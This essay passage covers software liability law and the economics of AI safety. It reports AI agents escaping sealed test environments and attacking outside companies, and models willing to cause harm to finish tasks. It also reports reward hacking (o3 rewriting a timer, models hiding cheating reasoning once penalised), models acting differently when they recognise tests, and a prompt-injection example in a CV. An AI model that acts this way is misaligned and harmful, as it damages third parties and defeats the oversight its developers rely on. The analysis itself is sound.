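Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company sells security products and has an interest in the comparison, but Stenberg describes the same imbalance. He finds that assessing a report takes hours or days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

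In these conditions, a program that rewards every valid report pays for reports that would probably have arrived free, and it lengthens the review queue. A bounty still makes sense for flaws that remain hard to find, particularly those a broker would also buy. Google's increase was well designed in this respect because it left the lowest rewards unchanged. For a project like curl, where over 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity, a bounty could pay only for serious flaws, and only when the report includes a short explanation, a working demonstration and a patch. Several of Anthropic's reports to curl included patches, a few of which needed almost no changes, but people had to write most of the fixes, and eleven of the problems were still open after two weeks.

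The scarcest resource is the time of people who know the code well enough to judge a report. A project can pay for more of that time, though new maintainers must first learn the code. Many companies depend on curl without paying for it. Making each company bear its own losses might not change that, because each would still benefit if another company paid. A contribution of a tenth of a cent per installation would raise $30 million, but nobody has the power to collect it.

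## Liability for hazards nobody knows how to remove

A court can make a company pay for the harm its product causes, although nobody can make curl's users share the cost of maintaining it. In *Information Security and Externalities* (2007), Schneier argued that vendors would find the right technical solutions if they had to pay for insecure software. A reader objected that even a company that hired good people and did everything right would still be at risk, because no software is completely secure. Schneier's argument works for flaws with a known remedy. When nobody knows a remedy, a liable company can pay for the harm, sell less of the product or do research, and its choice depends on the legal rule.

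### How the main rules differ

Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. European law adds a *development-risk defence*, which excuses a producer who proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), American courts typically apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a soft-drink bottle, and negligence to design defects, which affect every unit. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, a person injured by a badly designed product normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

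The company can answer that the safer design was beyond the *state of the art*, meaning it was not feasible at the time of sale. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a man had fallen from a moving motorboat, which turned and struck him with its propeller. The Texas Supreme Court let the dealer present evidence that automatic cut-off switches were not available when it sold the boat.

| Rule | Known hazard, no known fix | Hazard nobody could have discovered |
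|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Usually not liable, unless selling the product at all was careless | Not liable |
| Strict liability, no defence | Liable if the product is defective | Liable if the product is defective |
| Strict liability with the development-risk defence | Liable if the product is defective | Not liable |
| US rule for design defects | Usually not liable without a reasonable alternative design | Usually not liable |

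### What an industry does and what it could do

A company can't prove that it took reasonable care just by showing that its competitors did no better. The leading American authority is a 1932 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, which Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. An evening radio forecast had predicted stronger winds, but the tugs' only receivers were private sets that did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of an earlier forecast.

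Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed normal practice. The court held the tugs liable anyway, because an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The rule applies only when a precaution was available. A court could apply Hand's reasoning to a company that wrote a new payroll program in C in 2020, or to Microsoft in 2023, whose competitors already had the protections it lacked. Nobody knows how to build a flawless operating system of 30 million lines, so a court could not apply that reasoning to a company that failed to build one. The New Republic's *Why Is Our Cybersecurity So Insecure?* similarly argues that companies should answer for at least some vulnerabilities, though it concedes that perfectly secure software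 is a "pipedream". Its best example is the buffer overflow, an entirely preventable bug that was still among the most common and serious.

### Unknown risks and unavoidable risks

In 1985 a European directive made producers strictly liable for defective products. Its development-risk defence allowed a producer to escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, was not enough to discover the defect. The wording of the defence does not cover a producer who knows of a defect but can't remove it.

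Britain's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice ruled that the test is the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of the industry's usual practice or the producer's own ignorance. It dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the wording.

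The judges added that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had given research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria as an example of inaccessible knowledge. The NSA's secret knowledge of the flaw behind EternalBlue was even less accessible. But to use the defence for that flaw, Microsoft would also have to prove that nobody could have found it with publicly known methods.

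The main English decision on the defence is the Queen's Bench Division's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C, from March 1988 onwards, through blood transfusions and blood products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but no screening test was available until 1989, according to BIICL's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*. The Blood Authority argued that it had to supply hospitals and, unlike a commercial producer, could not withdraw its product.

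Mr Justice Burton ruled for the claimants. He held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and had received no warning, and that it did not matter whether the Authority could have avoided the infection. The development-risk defence failed because it protects producers only from unknown risks. Once some units of a product are known to be dangerous, the producer supplies the product at its own risk, even if it can't identify them.

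In case he was wrong about the law, Burton also examined what the Authority could have done. He found that available precautions would have materially reduced the number of infections, so the hazard was not entirely without a remedy. Other judges have read the defence more generously. In 1999 a court in Amsterdam accepted it for blood containing HIV that the tests of the day could not detect.

Producers seldom relied on the defence in its early years. In October 1995, seven years after Britain's law took effect, the British government told Parliament it knew of no case in any member state, including Britain, in which anyone had used the defence (Hansard, 1995).

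Most individual software flaws would fall outside the defence as well. A person found the division by zero in Suricata by reading the code, so a company that sold such a program could hardly prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw. A chip maker would have a better argument about Spectre, at least for processors it sold before researchers had any idea such an attack was possible. The defence therefore covers only a small part of what the difficulty explanation covers, because a flaw is still discoverable even if checking millions of lines of code to find it may cost too much.

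### The 2024 Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and expressly covers software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier products.

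A company can't escape this liability through a licence agreement, and it owes the victim full compensation even if a hacker's attack contributed to the harm. If a claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Those rules could include parts of the Cyber Resilience Act.

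But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, injury, harm to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. The Directive does not list leaks of data. Most of the losses in the Equifax, Microsoft and Bybit breaches would therefore fall outside it, as would the leak of a card number from a cropped photo. Victims may have claims under other laws, but the Directive alone makes companies bear far less than the whole loss.

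The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, so volunteers who write such software are not liable under it. But a company that builds the same code into a commercial product is liable if the code makes the product defective.

Manufacturers can still use the development-risk defence, but it now depends on what was known while they controlled the product, as well as at the time of sale. Being able to update a product counts as controlling it. If a company sells a phone in 2027 and can still update it in 2030, it probably can't excuse a danger that became discoverable in 2029 by pointing to what people knew in 2027.

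A separate rule covers missing security updates. A company can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect is due to the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and within the company's control. It can still use the development-risk defence if nobody could have discovered the flaw. Neither defence helps much with a known flaw that nobody knows how to patch, because the flaw was present from the start and can be discovered.

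Member states may also refuse the development-risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg abolished it under the 1985 rules, and a country can keep such a law if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government could deny the defence to makers of certain AI systems this way, although it might have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

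### When a company does better not to learn

The development-risk defence can discourage the research that would make a product safer. Suppose a company suspects that its product has a hidden hazard that will cause $100 million of harm. Research costing $10 million has a 20% chance of finding a fix that would cost almost nothing to apply. On average, the research prevents $20 million of harm, so it is worth doing.

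Under strict liability without the defence, the company expects to pay $100 million if it does nothing. If it does the research, it spends $10 million and still has an 80% chance of paying $100 million, so its expected total is $90 million and it chooses the research. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed more generally that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate risks, because they bear all the costs and receive all the benefits of what they learn.

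With the defence, the company pays nothing as long as nobody could have discovered the hazard. Research would cost it $10 million and might prove that the hazard exists without showing how to remove it.

| Situation | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with research |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $100 million | $90 million |
| Defence; failed research leaves the hazard undiscovered | $0 | $10 million |
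| Defence; failed research reveals the hazard | $0 | $90 million |
| Defence; everyone already knows of the hazard | $100 million | $90 million |

These figures assume that the product counts as defective and that the company keeps selling it. The last row shows an advantage of Burton's ruling. If known risks fall outside the defence, a company that knows of a hazard has a reason to look for a remedy.

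A company gains by not adding to knowledge of a risk, but not by refusing to read published research, because the test is what anyone could have known. This is a serious problem because producers are often the first to find evidence of a new risk, as the economists Finsinger and Simon observed in a passage quoted in *Liability for Unknown Risks* (Faure, Visscher and Weber, 2016). Negligence has a similar weakness if courts judge a company only by what people knew when it acted.

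Faure and colleagues doubt that lawsuits can do much to uncover unknown risks, and they prefer safety regulation combined with liability. A company must suspect a hazard before the threat of liability can persuade it to investigate. A regulator can require tests even when the company suspects nothing, although the regulator also has to know what to test for.

### Selling less of a dangerous product

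Liability can give companies a reason to look for a way to remove a hazard, but they may not find one. In the example, the research fails four times out of five. Liability can also reduce how much of a dangerous product companies sell. Faure and colleagues explain that under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that remain, however much it sells. Under strict liability, it has to count the expected harm from each sale as a cost. If no precaution reduces the danger, neither rule can make companies more careful than the other, so the rules mainly affect sales and research.

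Suppose the product in the example would earn the company $60 million before paying any compensation. Without a fix, the company would lose $40 million by selling it, so it keeps the product off the market. It still pays for the research, because a 20% chance of earning $60 million is worth $12 million, slightly more than the research costs. This is a good result if the product is worth little more to customers than its price.

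Now suppose the company would earn only $40 million but customers would gain another $70 million. Selling the product would bring $110 million of benefits and $100 million of harm, so society would be slightly better off with the product even if the hazard were never fixed. The company drops the product because it would have to pay for all the harm but would receive only $40 million of the benefit. It also cancels the research, since a 20% chance of earning $40 million is worth only $8 million.

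Similarly, several makers of childhood vaccines left the US market in the 1980s as lawsuits over rare injuries increased. In 1986 Congress set up a scheme that compensates injured children without proof of fault, funded by a tax on each dose. The scheme helped keep vaccines available, but it gives makers little reason to look for safer vaccines, because the tax does not fall when they find one.

A study for the European Commission predicted that abolishing the development-risk defence would considerably reduce radical innovation and basic research. That seems to contradict the first example, in which abolishing the defence led to more research, but it fits the second, in which the company gave up both the product and the research. The prediction came from a survey and case studies, and companies have an interest in warning against stricter liability. The study also predicted that the largest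 development risks would be uninsurable, although it found that insurance rates did not differ between countries with different versions of the rules.

### Safe harbours for software

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it follows specified practices. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed a law that would make software companies liable for insecure products but include a safe harbour for those that developed software securely. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office.

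In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), the legal scholar Jim Dempsey suggested making companies liable for well-known product flaws that they could easily have avoided. For more complicated flaws, a company could claim a safe harbour by showing that it had followed a good development process. This is close to the distinction in the counterfactual test, because the company would pay for flaws it knew how to prevent but not for those that remain despite good practice.

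A safe harbour removes the incentive to do more than it requires. Suppose the required practices cost $2 million and cut the expected harm from $100 million to $60 million. An optional further measure would cost $5 million and prevent another $20 million of harm. A company that bore the whole loss would adopt it, but a company inside the safe harbour would save nothing by doing so. It would also have no reason to sell less or look for new ways to reduce the harm.

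The result also depends on who writes the list. If the industry does, it can set its own standard of care, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do. Even an independent list goes out of date. One written in 2014 could not have included a stable version of Rust, and a company could have kept complying with that list for years after stable Rust appeared.

Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) argues that courts could expect software makers to limit the damage when their code fails, much as they do with car makers. Car makers can't prevent every crash, but American courts hold them liable for designs that make the injuries worse. RSA, for example, could have been liable for failing to isolate its token data, though not for the zero-day that let the attackers in. A company could meet this standard without finding the flaw, provided that it knew how to contain the consequences.

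### AI failures that everyone knows about

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove that someone was at fault. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. Some academic proposals go further and do not require fault.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that American courts should treat training and using the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for harm the system caused even if the system had no defect and nobody knew of a safer design.

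Weil also recognised that no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. He proposed compulsory insurance, and extra damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. Suppose a type of failure causes 50 small accidents for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe does $100 billion more damage than the developer could pay for. Adding $2 billion to the award for each small accident would make the developer liable for the whole expected loss. The weakness is that a court would have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes without data, because the catastrophes in question have never happened.

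Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed a system modelled on the liability rules for nuclear power. AI developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to buy insurance. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the developers' precautions. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but any loss above it falls on the victims or the taxpayer.

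Under existing European law, liability for a known but unsolved AI failure depends largely on whether the failure qualifies for the development-risk defence. Suppose an *AI agent*, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, permanently deletes a user's family photographs when asked to tidy her files. The 2024 Directive covers this loss. Developers know that agents sometimes misunderstand instructions, but nobody knows how to prevent this completely. On Burton's reasoning, the defence would fail because the general risk is known, even if nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. It would fail for the same reason in cases of prompt injection, where an AI system wrongly follows text that someone has placed in the material it reads. But Burton's decision does not bind courts in the EU, and some may prefer the Amsterdam court's approach.

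The developer could also argue that the agent was not defective. A product only has to be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and Burton acknowledged that the public might fully understand and accept a known risk, as it does with the side effects of some medicines. The developer would point to its warnings that the agent makes mistakes. Burton also relied on comparing infected blood with normal blood. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so the court would have no normal unit to compare with the faulty one. The court would have to decide how reliable an agent should be before it has permission to delete files.

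The defence is more likely to succeed for a failure that nobody has observed, though published speculation about the failure makes the outcome less clear. A paper arguing that AI models might one day deceive their testers does not enable a developer to discover whether its own model does so, but a published test for deception might. The companies that train the most capable models do much of the research on such tests, so the defence could give them a reason to do less of it.

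In an American state that requires plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design, the owner of the photographs could propose an agent that asks before it deletes anything or keeps a copy for 30 days, and a jury might well find that design reasonable. She could not propose an agent that never misunderstands instructions, because nobody knows how to build one. Liability would therefore give the developer a strong reason to add one of these safeguards, but much less reason to find out why its agent misunderstands people.

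## AI safety: what incentives explain

A company that had to pay for all the harm its AI models caused would have a strong reason to use every safeguard worth its price, but competition might still make it rush. In the earlier example of two companies racing for a market, both shipped an insecure product even though the winner paid for every breach. To apply the counterfactual test to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, we therefore have to suppose both that they pay for all the harm they cause and that they have no rivals.

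If nobody knew how to make a model safe, such a developer could put off building it, much as a liable company may withdraw a product whose hazard it can't remove. This would prevent the harm without solving the technical problem. But waiting can also do harm by delaying the benefits of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It therefore matters whether a developer could have prevented a failure without stopping its work.

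### Why a developer might skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In a simple version with two teams, each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team's speed is its skill minus *s*, and the faster team wins. The stronger team leads by *d* in skill. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

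To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the weaker team has to choose a level just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The weaker team will not try to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If its lead is half as large, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

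Both teams take these risks even though they would lose everything in a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous when outsiders bear part of the loss. If each team would instead keep half of what it values after a disaster, overtaking becomes a more attractive gamble, and the highest safety level the leader can maintain falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

These numbers are invented. The full model in *Racing to the precipice* also predicts more danger when teams are more numerous, more hostile, or know more about each other. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Inspectors who report only on a company's precautions need not create that incentive.

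*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that developers are more likely to cooperate rather than race if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a careful developer loses little when others are careless, and a careless one gains little when others are careful. Developers may overestimate how much their interests conflict, so correcting that belief could slow a race without any new law.

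Customers can't easily tell how carefully a developer trained its model, which adds to the problem. A careful developer therefore has trouble charging more, just as the owner of a good used car does when buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy and gave competition as the main reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

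Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk but it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race model predicts the most danger.

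The change is good evidence that competition affects what a developer will promise, but weaker evidence about how the developer will act. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The company can also revise the policy at any time, and the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four further revisions since February.

Technical difficulty also contributed to the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models became available before the studies ended. Anthropic also cited a RAND report, which judged that the security standard needed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently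 not possible". A developer without rivals could have waited for the laboratory results, but it would have had the same trouble meeting the security standard.

Anthropic also credits the old policy with leading it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it could apply the required protections in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. If Anthropic's account is right, a company's self-imposed rule was enough to produce some safeguards.

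### Known precautions missing from AI tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and it later found a fourth, from January. In all four, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the environment connected.

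In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on that setup as its only layer of defence. The changes it then made required no scientific breakthrough. Within about a month it introduced a monitor that can stop a model in the middle of an unauthorised action. It also asked its outside testers to verify before every test that the environment was sealed, and to tell the model what it was allowed to attack.

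OpenAI also had gaps in its monitoring, which focused on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for its more capable models. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored activity uses, an expense that a company in a race has a reason to avoid.

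Anthropic's training process gives more direct evidence of hurry. The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing practice tasks. If a task is badly designed, the model can earn the reward by cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating practice environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in over 10% of those in use. Some flawed environments had survived because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

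Anthropic tested how much such flaws matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Publicly available models did not misbehave as badly in the same simulations. More time to check training environments could therefore prevent some dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't believe cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

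Also in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It did this partly because its latest model had become valuable enough to attract capable thieves. The effort improved protection of the model and of customers' data but did not cover the tests that outside partners ran. This fits the externality explanation, since the company first protected things whose loss would hurt it and left a gap where a failure would hurt strangers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the company may not have thought of the tests.

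Both developers also paused work after the July disclosures. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses show that both developers could have been more cautious earlier. They don't show why the developers weren't, because no law had changed their share of the loss. The incidents embarrassed the developers, who also learned from them that the danger was greater than they had thought. Like Bybit's managers, they may have misjudged a risk they already had good reason to avoid.

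### Insiders who blame competition

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the public letter "Pacing the Frontier". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents it as a demand to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was similarly cautious, placing the need for slower progress "at some point in the future". The letter therefore shows that many insiders doubted the companies could slow down together without help, but it does not show that all of them wanted an immediate slowdown.

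Amodei went further in September, arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models and that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators lasting access to their companies, much like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments.
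3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The proposal needs government involvement partly because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on technical difficulty. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk. Similarly, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no developer has solved *alignment* (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend) or monitoring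 well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). On this view, competition is dangerous because it leaves too little time to solve hard problems.

Insiders know best what pressure they work under, but they may also gain from the rules they propose. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that strict rules would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Anthropic will be paying its own inspector, as vendors do under the Common Criteria. A self-interested proposal can still be correct, but we should give Amodei's word less weight than evidence of how developers behave when the rules change.

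### What has happened since October

On 30 November Anthropic announced another delay. It had put off *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei again argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He said the company wanted better security and alignment before starting, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay could use up half of it.

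UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will recover some of the lost time.

These voluntary pauses suggest that competition leaves developers some choice. A reputation for caution may even help a company compete. Amodei says that when new employees tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the rivals become more interested in adopting it.

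But outsiders have trouble checking how much a company gives up by pausing. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released new models in September and November. Anthropic also listed its shares on 19 November, so it had a reason to impress investors. Before the listing, it warned them in a legal filing, quoted in the same post, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company has little reason to invent such a warning, so the filing is better evidence of competitive pressure than an essay that calls for regulation.

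Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. It would accept a delay four to six times as long if its rivals had to accept it too, which also suggests how strong the competitive pressure is. The comparison is rough, because Amodei describes the 14-day rule as an experiment and a law might suit Anthropic for other reasons. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the wait.

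Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that outside evaluators have not received all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also quotes Amodei's view that developers should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. The counterfactual test requires developers to bear the full cost, but under this negligence rule they would not pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

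It is too early to know whether Anthropic will put safety first when doing so becomes expensive. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) raised the same question about the summer's pauses, because market pressure may determine how long they last. A pause that ends when the work is finished would count against the incentive explanation, and one that ends when a rival releases a better model would support it.

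### Which failures known practice would have prevented

Anthropic later published a detailed assessment of its four incidents. It believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it withdrew that judgement after studying the models' behaviour. One model had ignored strong evidence that it was attacking real systems, and it usually continued even when researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the damage would be real.

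| Failure | Would known practice have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests | Yes, by checking that the environment was sealed |
| Anthropic did not notice the January incident for months | Probably, by monitoring tests as they ran |
| OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked other companies | Partly; wider monitoring might have stopped the attacks sooner, but no test environment is certain to be free of flaws |
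| Flawed practice tasks remained in training | Mostly, by creating them more slowly and checking them better |
| Models were willing to cause harm to finish a task | No; better training reduces this but does not eliminate it |
| Tests before release did not reveal that willingness | No; developers can test for behaviour they have seen, but not reliably for new kinds |
| A leading state could steal a model | No, at least not by one company acting alone |

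A developer that bore the full cost of its failures and had no rivals would probably have avoided most of those in the first four rows. It would have had time to check its environments and a reason to pay for monitoring. It could also have kept its models away from other people's systems until it understood them better. That would have limited the damage from the remaining failures but not fixed them.

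The remaining problems may take far longer to solve than any pause so far has lasted. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. Anthropic's newer models have improved, but not enough to refute his argument. In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model responsible would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Because the models' outputs identified the scenario as a simulation, nobody knows how often they would do the same to a real target.

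## AI alignment: what stays unsolved when incentives are strong

The test failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 mainly hurt other organisations, so weak incentives could explain why the developers had not prevented them. Failures that drive away a developer's own customers are a better test of whether technical difficulty is the cause. A bank will hesitate to buy an AI agent that a stranger can hijack by email, and a software company will pay less for a coding model that fakes its results. Developers have worked on both problems for years without solving either.

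### Three parts of the problem

To align an AI system, a developer has to specify the intended behavior, train the system to behave that way in new situations, and check that it does.

Developers can now state much of what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI does this in its published Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in its published constitution for Claude models. Recent models can apply such rules sensibly to many cases that nobody listed, but no document settles every case. Someone who asks an agent to finish a job wants it to get past small obstacles, though not by borrowing a colleague's password, and reasonable people would disagree about many cases in between. The developer also has to turn its rules into a score for training, and the score captures only part of what the developer meant.

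Training works well in situations that resemble the training tasks, but it can fail elsewhere, because different aims may earn the same score in training and lead to different behaviour later. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. During training, reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin. Nobody can yet reliably predict which of several such aims a large model will learn.

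Developers check models mostly with tests, which cover a tiny part of the inputs a model will receive. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 100 million tasks a day, that would mean 30,000 daily failures, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take forbidden actions covertly, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

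### Models that exploit their scoring

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points rather than for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players.

More capable models do the same thing in more sophisticated ways. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports that o3, when asked to make a program run faster, rewrote the timer that measured the speed. The model exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked it ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. Stating the task more clearly would probably not have been enough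 to prevent this, because the model could already describe what the user wanted.

Customers who pay for working code lose out when a model cheats, so developers have a reason to stop it, although high test scores also help to sell a model. Anthropic found flaws in over 10% of its practice tasks, which suggests that more care would remove some of the cause. The rest is harder to remove because developers can correct only the cheating they notice. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a second model could often catch cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. But when they also penalised the first model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing those thoughts down.

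### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains prompt injection with the example of a recruiter's AI system. The system receives an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV ordering the system to approve the application, the system may obey. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

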